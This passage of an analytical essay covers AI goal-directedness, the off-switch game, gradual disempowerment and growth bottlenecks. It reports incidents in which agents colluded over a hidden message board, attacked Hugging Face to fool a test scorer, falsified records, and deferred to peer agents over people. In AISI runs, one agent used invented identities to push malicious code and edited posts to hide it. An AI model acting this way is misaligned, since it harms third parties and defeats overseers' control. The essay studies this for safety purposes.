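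One reply is that the persistence can come from the instruction or the scaffold. The scaffold puts the instruction in front of the model at every step, and a developer can program it to reject "finished" as an answer until the tests pass. Even a forgetful model would look determined in such a loop. If the engineer changed her instruction, the same system would work just as hard on the new one.

The reply works for the target, but less well for the skill. METR's finding about adapting to mistakes suggests that models themselves have become better at getting past obstacles. They could have that skill without any fixed aim of their own, as a taxi driver can be good at avoiding roadworks and still go wherever the passenger asks. Researchers can test this by changing the instruction halfway through a job, or by leaving open a shortcut that passes the check without doing the work. Some agents do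 take such shortcuts. METR screens its runs for them with software, and several people review the suspicious ones. An agent that takes a shortcut is persistent in getting a good score rather than in following the instruction. This is a small-scale example of the kind of gap that Soares's second claim is about.

### How the forecasts turned out

Karnofsky was right about the first general systems the public used. In 2022, ChatGPT answered questions and left people to act on the answers. One commenter in *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?* (2023) gave him credit for this, but thought Gwern's prediction was proving more accurate because companies were already turning chatbots into agents as fast as they could. Karnofsky was also right that developers can separate calculating from acting, but he wrongly inferred that they usually would.

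Yudkowsky judged the incentives more accurately. But he had presented working out what a user wants as an unsolved problem that needed specialists in the mathematics of safe AI, whereas models became fairly good at it by imitating human writing. Another commenter in the 2023 discussion recalled an older thought experiment in which a machine told to fill a cauldron floods the room, and pointed out that ChatGPT rarely takes requests so literally.

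Gwern best predicted the shift from predictors to agents, though the order of events doesn't fit his second argument well. He wrote that a tool AI "cannot lift itself up by its bootstraps". Yet language models got most of their general knowledge by predicting a fixed collection of text they had no part in choosing, and were trained by reward afterwards.

Karnofsky foresaw that people would give tools more freedom, but he imagined them dropping human review one step at a time, after each step had proved reliable. OpenAI's researchers have moved faster. They let agents work for hours on jobs that the agents fail to complete unaided more than half the time. That can be sensible if someone checks the result and a failed attempt wastes only computing time. It is riskier when the agent can spend money or change things outside the company.

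## Does an agent pursuing a human's goal stay under control?

An engineer can supply an agent's goal and still lose control of the agent. The engineer may misspecify the goal, training may have given the agent a different goal, or the agent may adopt harmful sub-goals while pursuing a good goal.

### How a supplied goal can go wrong

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a famous case of a misspecified goal. About a decade ago, a program learned to play a boat-racing game for points. Its developers wanted it to finish the race, but it could also score by hitting targets along the course, so it learned to hit the same targets over and over and never finished. The program did what the score rewarded, and the developers could fix the problem by changing the score.

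A mislearned goal is harder to fix because the goal people stated may already be correct. OpenAI trains some models to work with other agents through a dedicated tool. It later found rare cases in training where agents without the tool, which should have worked alone, left notes for one another in shared systems and began to collaborate. OpenAI believes this behaviour came from the teamwork training. The developers wanted the models to cooperate when told to, but the training seems to have taught them to cooperate whenever they can. Someone who tells such an agent to work alone is relying on that instruction to override a habit learned in training.

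An agent can develop harmful sub-goals even if it has learned the right goal. Suppose the battery company's agent needs the testing laboratory on Thursday, but another team has booked it. The agent finds a colleague's password in a shared folder and could use it to cancel the booking. This would help it find a cheaper cathode, and the engineer's instruction doesn't rule it out. One could call this misspecification too, since a complete goal would have covered other people's bookings and passwords. But extra access would help with almost any task, so researchers can predict this kind of problem without knowing the task.

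### Why an agent might avoid being stopped

In a 1951 radio talk, Alan Turing suggested that people might keep intelligent machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines how difficult that would be. Unlike some others, Stephen Omohundro had argued in 2008 that a machine would have a reason to resist even if nobody programmed it to preserve itself, because surviving helps it achieve nearly any objective. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and a co-author of *The Off-Switch Game*, summarized the argument as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The philosopher Nick Bostrom applied the same reasoning to other sub-goals, such as acquiring resources and preventing changes to one's goals, and named the pattern instrumental convergence.

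Suppose the battery agent has an 80% chance of finding a good cathode if nobody interrupts it, and there is a 25% chance that the engineer will stop it first. Its chance of success is then 0.75 × 0.8 = 60%. Blocking the engineer's stop order would raise that to 80%. An agent whose only goal was to find the cathode would therefore block the order if it could, even without a goal of staying switched on.

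The argument depends on several conditions. The agent must choose actions for their effect on a later result, which a script that sorts compounds by price doesn't do. It must be able to foresee the interruption and have some way to prevent it. Its goal must give too little weight to obeying the engineer. The attempt must also be worth the risk. If trying to block the order had a 30% chance of getting the agent shut down immediately, the agent would succeed only 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% of the time, so it would do better not to try. Good monitoring can therefore deter even an agent with a bad goal, at least while the monitoring works.

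An agent rewarded for accepting a stop order will still resist if the reward is too small, and will try to get itself stopped if the reward is too large. In 2015, Soares and colleagues looked for a way to balance these incentives. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, that approach could at best make a machine indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off.

### The off-switch game

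Russell objects to the traditional approach in AI research, in which a machine takes its objective as given and optimises it. People can't write down everything they want, and a machine that is certain of an incomplete objective will treat correction as an obstacle. He and his co-authors propose machines that try to do what people want while remaining uncertain about what that is.

In their off-switch game, the machine is considering an action and has three options. It can act at once, switch itself off, or tell a person its plan and wait. If it waits, she can let it go ahead or switch it off. Suppose that the action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and that she knows which but the machine doesn't. The expected values are

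- act at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2
- switch itself off: 0
- wait for her decision: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Waiting is worth 4 more than acting because she will stop the action only if it would be bad for her. A machine that pursues her goal therefore has a reason to keep its off switch working. It loses that reason if being switched off has nothing to do with whether the action would be good for her. If lightning had a 50% chance of switching the machine off, waiting would be worth only 1, and acting would be better.

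The reason also disappears if the machine is certain. If it knows that the action is worth +10, acting and waiting both yield 10. And it weakens if the person makes mistakes. Let p be the machine's probability that the action is good, and let e be the probability that she makes the wrong choice. Acting yields 10(2p − 1) and waiting yields 10(p − e), so

gain from waiting = 10 × (1 − p − e)

as long as p is at least 0.5. The machine should wait only if she is wrong less often than it would be.

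| Machine's probability that the action is good | Gain if she never errs | Gain if she errs 5% of the time | Gain if she errs 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| 0.90 | 1.0 | 0.5 | −1.0 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | −0.4 | −1.9 |
| 1.00 | 0 | −0.5 | −2.0 |

In the bottom row, any human error gives the machine a reason to bypass the person. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches the same conclusion in a model where the machine must estimate the person's preferences from what she communicates. When she is fallible, the machine will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about those preferences.

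In this model, a machine is sometimes right to bypass people. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. But as a machine gets better at predicting what people want, it has less reason to ask them, so better AI may not be easier to control.

The machine may also be overconfident. Suppose it puts p at 0.99 when the true figure is 0.6, and the person errs 5% of the time. It calculates an expected value of 9.8 for acting and 9.4 for waiting, so it acts. At the true p, acting yields 2 on average, while waiting would yield 5.5.

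Developers can't solve this by making the machine as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a machine is less useful when it is more uncertain than the evidence justifies, especially if it has many actions to choose from. Asking also takes people's time. If answering each question took time worth 2 to the engineer, the machine should ask her at p = 0.6 but not at p = 0.9, even if she never made a mistake.

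The game also assumes that the machine's real aim is to benefit the person, so it deals well with misspecified goals but poorly with mislearned ones. If training has taught an agent to get high scores, it will take an engineer reaching for the switch only as a sign that she is about to lower its score. Even an agent with the right aim may have other ways to learn what the engineer wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that it might then disable the switch, gather that information and decide for itself.

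### Goals as incomplete contracts

In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield compare misspecified goals with incomplete contracts, which economists and lawyers have studied for decades. When the battery company hires a testing laboratory, the contract sets a price, a deadline and a number of samples, but it probably doesn't cover what happens if a sample catches fire next to another customer's. A complete contract would need a clause for every possible event, so real contracts have gaps, which laws, professional standards and ordinary decency help to fill.

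A reward function has gaps for the same reason. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the comparison to language models. A complete contract with a chatbot would define the right reward for every possible answer to every possible prompt, which nobody can do. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore suggest that researchers try to build AI that fills such gaps as people do, by connecting an instruction to the norms around it.

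The comparison has limits. The laboratory has its own interests, so the company has to pay it and may threaten to sue. *The Off-Switch Game* assumes an artificial agent has no such interests, so misalignment arises only because nobody can specify the right reward for every situation. That assumption seems too optimistic if training can leave a model with unintended habits. An agent also has no money or reputation to lose, so knowing a norm may not be enough to make it comply.

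### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents tasks from a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to use a known weakness in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden string of characters, and the instructions ruled out other methods. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

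These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 transcripts. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

Early accounts described the attack as a hunt for answers. Fortune (2026) reported in late July that the models had been looking through Hugging Face's datasets for solutions that would let them pass the test. METR concluded in August that they mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. It examined the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour:

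| Reason for joining (agents could have several) | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Wider access to systems or credentials | 66 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The scorer was the main motive for about 60 of them, and solutions or records for about 30.

Greenblatt (2026), the investigator from Redwood, writes that within four hours the agents had found a general way to cheat, which let them work out the hidden string for any task without using the weakness. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and expected the scorer to check their method too, so they spent days attacking another company to get around that check. OpenAI's version had no such check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the strings.

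They also knew that the attack went beyond their instructions. METR found agents writing that it was out of scope, and in the transcripts it checked for this, none concluded that it was part of the task. One agent reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part. Across all the transcripts, METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting people, and none did.

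The 1,200 agents were a small share of the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched, but many of the others may never have found the message board. Over 90% of the 533 agents already active there before the attack quickly joined in.

METR's evidence about motives is weaker than its evidence about actions. An agent's written reasoning may not reveal everything that influenced it, and the investigators couldn't read all the transcripts themselves. They had GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also taken part in the attack, do most of the analysis. They warn that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they didn't have time to check the table of motives in detail.

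The agents clearly adopted the sub-goal of gaining access. METR's report contains much less evidence of the other classic sub-goal, avoiding shutdown. When Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July, some wrote that they would wait, and one told the others that its credential no longer worked. Agents often looked for ways around automated security checks, but rarely reasoned about hiding from people. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified records, and those that METR found were small tests of ways to fool the scorer. METR examined only the period up to 13 July, but OpenAI reports that by 19 July, agents had gained administrator access to part of its research network.

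Some agents even gave up on their own tasks so that others could learn from the result, either by ending their runs early or by risking breaking the software they needed. Many of these agents had little computing budget left or thought they had already failed, so they often gave up little. Still, nobody had asked them to help the group. Neither following instructions nor seeking a high score describes this behaviour well.

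### The UK's 122 test runs

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, discovered a smaller incident that month. According to its *Incident Report*, agents had to solve a security challenge on a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

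| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% |

In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It used several invented identities to pressure a volunteer to approve the code. When someone challenged it, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

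Most runs went as AISI intended. The shares in the table are rough guides at best. The ten runs were not independent, because one agent left public instructions that later agents found and used. Most of the 19 actions were part of a single sustained effort by one agent. AISI can't yet tell when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people rather than characters in a test. It also can't say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, since the public can't use the models in this configuration.

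### Badly designed tests or badly trained models?

Many of these problems look like ordinary engineering faults. OpenAI gave the agents tasks that were often impossible, huge amounts of computing power and no good way to give up. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. OpenAI had monitoring software that reads models' reasoning, but didn't run it on these tests. The company estimates that the current version of the software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. An internal team had seen an agent using a message board in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in July didn't know how significant this was. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure*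 (2026) emphasises gaps in monitoring and governance.

OpenAI also built a new test of how often a model compromises infrastructure while attempting ExploitGym tasks. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the software and standing rules of the public ChatGPT. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's technical account told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously.

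The engineering view is convincing about prevention, since solvable tasks, tighter isolation and working monitors might well have stopped the attack. It explains the agents' behaviour less well, because they had a clear instruction about the permitted method and recognised that they were going beyond it. OpenAI's own analysis also points to training. During a training run that contributed to the main model, attempts to cheat by probing the surrounding systems became more frequent, and the training reinforced them. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company concluded the incident was a failure of alignment as much as of security.

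To separate a faulty instruction from a goal of the system's own, researchers can change one part of the situation at a time:

| Change | Faulty instruction | Learned habit of seeking high scores | Access as a goal in itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the task and state its limits clearly | Agent stays within the limits | Agent still cheats if cheating is easier | Agent still seeks access |
| Show the agent that extra access can't raise its score | Little effect | Agent stops seeking access | Agent still seeks access |
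| Give it an unrelated task it can easily finish | Agent finishes and stops | Agent finishes and stops | Agent seeks access anyway |

The incidents cover parts of these tests. Some of AISI's prompts wrongly implied that the agent couldn't succeed without going beyond the task, which supports the faulty-instruction explanation. But agents sometimes misbehaved in the same way when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge as intended. OpenAI's hundredfold reduction shows that the behaviour depends heavily on the setting, but not why, because the comparison changed both the instructions and the surrounding software.

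Extra access at Hugging Face couldn't raise the agents' scores, but they didn't know that. Their persistence therefore fits a learned habit of seeking high scores, and there is little sign that most of them valued access for its own sake. A second habit, learned from training in teamwork, would better explain why some agents sacrificed their own runs. Neither habit requires a hidden plan, but the engineer couldn't remove either by writing a better instruction.

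METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the most useful questions here, including how the behaviour arose in training and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and have the motives behind the most serious ones investigated, ideally by independent researchers. One investigator, giving a personal view on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

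### Asking the wrong party

In the off-switch game, the machine tells a person its plan and waits. The agents in the Hugging Face attack sometimes asked one another for permission instead. One wanted to email the owner of a dataset but worried that this would be manipulative, so it asked the group to consent or veto. Another agent vetoed the email, and the first obeyed. In another case, an agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. A second agent wrote "GO" and set a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and continued.

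So the agents could recognise a norm and defer to a decision, as Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield hoped. But they deferred to other agents, which had no authority over the work, and the people with that authority saw neither plan. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on 20 July, 12 days after the agents had set up the message board.

OpenAI now plans to train models to distrust unauthorised instructions, and to reward them for stopping or asking when a task is broken. But to reward an agent for correctly reporting that a task is impossible, the developer must know which tasks are impossible, and even ExploitGym couldn't always determine this for its own tasks. If the developer guesses wrong, training may teach the agent to give up on tasks that are merely hard, or to keep trying when it should stop.

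## Can people lose control while they still set every goal?

Even if every AI system does what people tell it, unlike the agents that attacked Hugging Face, people could still lose control in two ways. They might stop making decisions they could make well, because checking takes too much attention. Companies and governments might also stop responding to people once they no longer need people's work, taxes and cooperation.

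### Why people hand over decisions they could improve

Agrawal and colleagues model the first process in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*. They use the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole's distinction between formal authority, which is the right to decide, and real authority, which belongs to whoever determines the decision. A busy manager may have formal authority but accept whatever her subordinate recommends, which lets him pursue his own interests. Agrawal and colleagues replace the subordinate with a machine that has no such interests, and some real authority still passes to it.

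In the model, a person can spot hidden costs that the machine misses, but she gets worse at it as she supervises more kinds of decision. Suppose the battery company's agent makes five kinds of decision, and hidden problems would cost the company $100,000 in fire safety, $80,000 in supplier contracts, $60,000 in test design, $20,000 in shipping and $10,000 in office supplies. If the engineer supervises only fire safety, she catches 90% of its problems. Each additional kind she supervises lowers her success rate across all of them by ten percentage points.

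| Kinds supervised, costliest first | Cost of problems in them | Share she catches | Losses she prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100,000 | 90% | $90,000 |
| 2 | $180,000 | 80% | $144,000 |
| 3 | $240,000 | 70% | $168,000 |
| 4 | $260,000 | 60% | $156,000 |
| 5 | $270,000 | 50% | $135,000 |

She prevents the most losses by supervising three. If she added shipping, she would prevent $12,000 of losses there but miss another $24,000 in the other three. So she leaves shipping to the agent, even though she would catch most of its mistakes there.

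Higher stakes can lead her to supervise fewer kinds of decisions. If fire-safety decisions came up four times as often, $400,000 would depend on them. Supervising two kinds of decisions would then prevent $384,000 of losses, compared with $378,000 for three, so she would hand over test design as well. Agrawal and colleagues prove more generally that as situations where human judgment matters most become more common, people concentrate on them and leave a wider range of other decisions to machines.

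This is sensible management, and the engineer can take back shipping decisions at any time. But the model assumes that she knows in advance how much each kind of decision matters. If a shipping decision could start a warehouse fire, she may not find out, because she no longer reviews those decisions. The model also leaves out forgetting. After two years away from shipping, she may no longer be able to catch 60% of the mistakes.

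### How closely do people supervise agents?

The best data come from programmers, who adopted agents early. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people used its coding agent, Claude Code, which at that time asked for approval before each action unless the user changed the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions behind them let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the stretch of work that follows one message from the user.)

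Anthropic concludes that experienced users shift from approving every step to intervening when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but not all interruptions are corrections. About a third supplied missing context or corrected the agent, while 17% came from users who found it slow or excessive. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have trusted the agent more from the start. On Anthropic's wider service, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones, perhaps because complex tasks have too many steps to approve.

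*SWE-chat*, an independent study from Stanford (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), found a lot of active supervision. It collected almost 18,000 sessions from programmers who had agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted 4.5% of turns, and after another 45.7% they corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure. The agent asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns, far less often than in Anthropic's data.

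Users objected about as often when the agent wrote nearly all the code as when it wrote less. These sessions grew from under 20% of the total in February to over half in recent months. Users' objections didn't catch every problem, and an automatic scanner found 0.47 new security weaknesses per 1,000 lines in this code, compared with 0.12 in code people wrote themselves. Baumann and colleagues studied early adopters on public projects, so other programmers may supervise more or less.

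Long runs look much less supervised than ordinary ones, partly because of how researchers measure them. jellyfishresearch's *AI Agent Autonomy*, a report from a software-analytics company, found that 83% of the longest turns had little human involvement, compared with 9% of ordinary ones. But a turn in this dataset ends when the person steps in, so it can rarely get long unless the person stays away. The data also don't show whether a user who steps in is stopping the agent or adding information.

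Approving an action may not involve much thought either. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. This fits the attention model, since a plan settles many later steps at once. The approval rate could be high because most requests are safe, so Anthropic also hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of them refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

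Anthropic published the result to justify replacing most of these requests with automatic checks. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose. But that was just as true at the start of a session, so low stakes alone don't explain why they got worse. By the fiftieth request, the right to refuse gave most of them very little control.

Approvals are only part of supervision. In interviews for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), developers also described planning the work with the agent and listing forbidden actions before it started. People can also get better at checking. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants worked on tasks in which the software had a hidden defect, such as faulty refund logic, that rerunning the supplied example might not expose. They did better in the second round because they chose better checks and understood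 the results, not because they checked more often.

### What if institutions no longer need people?

The engineer can start checking shipping again whenever she likes. A whole society may find it harder to take decisions back. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could permanently lose influence without any sudden takeover by AI. Their argument has six steps:

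1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people's interests fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees this.
2. People keep them that way partly through deliberate acts, such as voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without human work and thought.
3. If AI does the work and the thinking, the systems depend less on people, and both kinds of influence weaken.
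4. Where a system already rewards something harmful, AI may pursue the reward more effectively than people did.
5. The systems affect one another. A company that gains economic power can use it to change the law, for instance.
6. If they all drift in the same direction, people may end up unable to command resources or influence events, and perhaps unable to meet their basic needs.

In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending is about 70% of the economy. Companies make what people want because people have money, and most people have money because someone needs their work. Governments likewise need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate.

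Suppose a government gets 70% of its revenue from taxes on wages. A strike that stops half of all paid work would cost it 35% of its revenue while the strike lasts. If taxes on automated companies later replace most of that money and wage taxes provide only 10%, the same strike would cost it 5%. Workers would still have the right to strike, but the government would have much less reason to negotiate.

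People can lose control this way without any AI system disobeying. The tax software collects taxes, the companies' agents make profits, and the police force's drones follow orders. Kulveit and colleagues write that the drift can occur while each system "successfully follows the local specification of its goals". People might not become poorer, either. In the milder version of the scenario, they live well on investments or government payments but make a shrinking share of economic decisions.

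Kulveit and colleagues also think that attempts to fix one system can weaken another. For example, a government could replace lost wages by taxing automated companies and paying everyone an income. But people would then depend for their living on a government that no longer needs their taxes.

The argument's closest real example is the "rentier state", which lives on oil or similar income and tends to be less accountable to its citizens. The example is suggestive, but Norway has earned a great deal from oil and is still a democracy. It had strong democratic institutions before it found the oil, so the order of events may matter. The argument also assumes that AI will eventually compete with people at nearly all mental work, and it is much weaker if large areas of work remain human.

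### Could owners and voters still be in charge?

If AI systems are obedient, someone is giving them orders. Shareholders could tell a company's agents to stop polluting, and voters could elect a government that regulates those agents. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which defends a corporate form for AI agents, relies on this kind of human control when it considers disempowerment, saying that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI.

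Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to continue but to matter less, as politicians turn to AI for advice and use it to draft and carry out laws. That doesn't seem enough on its own to make people lose control, because politicians already rely on civil servants whose work they can't check in detail.

Enforcement is the harder problem. An official who ignores an election result has to face crowds in the street, and judges, soldiers and civil servants who may refuse to help. If obedient machines replaced those officials and soldiers and could disperse the crowds, the outcome would depend on whose orders the machines followed. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) makes a similar point. If AI remains a tool, the outcome depends on how much the people who control it care about everyone else, and if laws are supposed to restrain those people, it depends on who enforces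 the laws.

In that case most people lose control, but a few gain it. Competition could leave even the owners with less control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) notes that one party can gain control at another's expense, but that several parties can also lose it at once.

Suppose two battery companies use AI agents to negotiate contracts. If both have people review the contracts, each earns $10 million. If neither does, they sign some bad contracts and each earns $8 million. If only one reviews, it loses orders to its faster rival and earns $5 million, while the rival earns $12 million. Each company earns more by dropping the review, whatever the other does, so both drop it and each earns $8 million. Both still set their agents' goals and could reinstate the review, but neither can get back to $10 million by doing so alone.

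Voters could still solve the owners' problem by backing a law that requires review. Whether they would do so depends on how much influence the companies have over the law by then, and on whether rival countries pass the same law.

### Will people resist, and will they have time?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing feedback that makes the problem worse but not feedback that would slow it. People who see their jobs and influence disappearing can organise, vote for bans or refuse to use the products. He expects serious social conflict, possibly before advanced AI arrives, because people react to what they think is coming.

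Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and coordinate, and answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion. But Jedlička is right that a society rarely gives up its power without resisting. He doesn't show that the resistance would succeed, and he aims only to widen the range of futures that people consider. Resistance probably has a much better chance if it starts early, while employers still need their workers and a strike can hurt them.

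Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect people to have plenty of time to adapt. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform society. They distinguish progress in AI methods from the development of useful products and the adoption of those products, and argue that adoption is limited by how quickly people and organisations can change. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect caution and regulation to slow adoption further in fields where mistakes are dangerous, such as medicine.

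Narayanan and Kapoor also expect human work to change rather than vanish. During the Industrial Revolution, machines took over much manual labour, and many people moved to operating and supervising them. Similarly, they think a growing share of jobs will consist of specifying what AI should do and keeping it under control. Organisations can use audits, limits on access and automatic fail-safes, so people needn't watch every step. They think companies will often want such controls anyway, since unreliable AI is bad for business, and that regulation should cover the cases where companies don't.

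Evidence from programmers supports part of this. Users do spend much of their time specifying what they want and correcting the results, and the testers' poor record with dangerous commands is a reason to prefer other controls to constant approvals. But programmers have handed over coding within months, not decades. Software may be unusual because it is easy to test and undo, and hospitals may well take far longer.

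Later in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint article with the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress. They accepted that a much more general AI would not be a normal technology if companies built and deployed it soon. This narrows their disagreement with Kulveit and colleagues, whose argument is about AI that can also replace the supervisors. Slow adoption would give people more time to prepare for such systems, but people might still lose their influence once the systems are everywhere.

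### Which people choose the objective?

Humans can keep control of AI even if very few people share in that control. In *The Means of Prediction* (2025), the Oxford economist Kasy argues that stories about humans against machines hide this. He defines AI as automated decision-making that maximises some measurable reward, so somebody has to pick the reward. In practice, he argues, that choice belongs to whoever controls the "means of prediction" (the data, computing power, expertise and energy that AI requires).

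A social media company might tell its AI system to maximise ad clicks. If the system does this well and users become miserable, Kasy would say that the optimisation worked, but the objective was good for the owners and bad for the users. He therefore wants people affected by AI decisions to have a democratic say over AI's objectives, in workplaces as well as through governments.

If Kasy means that owners always get what they ask for, he underrates the technical problem, since the developers of the Hugging Face agents didn't. But if we assume that AI obeys, as Kulveit and colleagues largely do, his question is hard to avoid. His remedy is democratic control, which is one of the things they say could erode.

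The same question arises when a user types her own instruction, because the developer has already set rules for the system. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) considers whether such rules can coerce users who disagree with them. It argues that any coercion would come from the people who define the rules, and that the AI would only be their tool. Whether a rule is coercive depends on the circumstances, presumably including how easily the user can switch to another system.

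Vendors also influence how much people supervise AI. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans. In this mode, software reviews most actions instead of the user. Users can switch back, and those who had already set their own default kept it. A company's administrators can also choose the default for all their staff. So an engineer still writes every instruction, but her employer and her vendor may have decided how much of the work she sees before it happens. The change also makes future data harder to interpret. If 80% of new users let the agent run without approvals next year, they might trust it, or they might just never have changed the default.

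## Does human goal-setting limit economic growth?

AI systems may soon do far more work than people have time to direct. Someone has to decide what each system should work on and whether the result is good. If all machine work needs some of this direction, human time could limit growth however cheap the machines become. Economists call such an input a bottleneck, meaning that production requires it and it grows more slowly than the other inputs.

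The prediction-machine economists found that prediction is worth little to a company that hasn't exercised judgment. Growth economists apply a similar idea to whole economies, where the size of the effect depends on how easily one input can replace another.

### How a bottleneck caps output

A standard formula makes the argument precise:

Y = (αA^ρ + (1 − α)H^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Y is output, A is machine work, and H is human direction, meaning goal-setting and checking, which by assumption no machine can do. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much machine work contributes. The parameter ρ sets how easily machine work and human direction can replace each other. Economists usually convert it into the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − ρ). If the elasticity is 0.5 and machine work becomes 10% cheaper relative to human direction, firms use only about 5% more machine work for each hour of direction.

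Suppose α is 0.9 and both A and H start at 1, so output is also 1. Human direction then stays at 1 while machine work grows:

| Machine work (A) | Output if ρ = −3 (elasticity 0.25) | Output if ρ = −1 (elasticity 0.5) | Output if ρ = 0 (elasticity 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.68 | 1.82 | 1.87 |
| 10 | 2.15 | 5.26 | 7.94 |
| 100 | 2.15 | 9.17 | 63.10 |
| Unlimited | 2.15 | 10.00 | No limit |

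When ρ is negative, A^ρ shrinks towards zero as A grows, and output approaches (1 − α)^(1/ρ) × H. With ρ = −1, unlimited machine work therefore raises output at most tenfold. With ρ = −3, it raises output only about 2.2-fold, and a tenfold increase in machine work already achieves nearly all of that. There is no ceiling when the elasticity is 1 or more. (At exactly 1, the formula turns into A^0.9 × H^0.1.)

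The most the economy can produce is proportional to H, the amount of direction people supply, so doubling H would double that maximum. Once machine work is abundant, output can still grow, but only about as fast as human direction does.

### Weak links

In 2017, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones explained how AI could take over many tasks without causing explosive growth. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) summarises their argument that even fully automating some tasks raises output by only a finite amount if automated and human tasks are complements. Charles Jones restated this in 2026 in terms of weak links, where the weakest of several complementary tasks limits what they produce together.

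The same logic applies to prices. If each input in the formula earns what it adds to output, machine work starts with 90% of income. With ρ = −1, its share falls to 47% when A reaches 10 and to 8% when A reaches 100. By then machines do nearly all the work, but most of the income goes to whatever is still scarce. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. The usual example is a string quartet performance, which gets more expensive relative to factory goods because nobody can play the piece faster.

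*Transformative AI and Firms* (Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs, 2025) suggests that growth might be limited by the work AI influences least. A firm can more easily delegate a task to a machine if it can state the objective, so measurable tasks may become the most productive. For example, a battery company can easily delegate finding a cathode that costs 20% less, but it can't as easily delegate deciding whether it should still be making this kind of battery in ten years.

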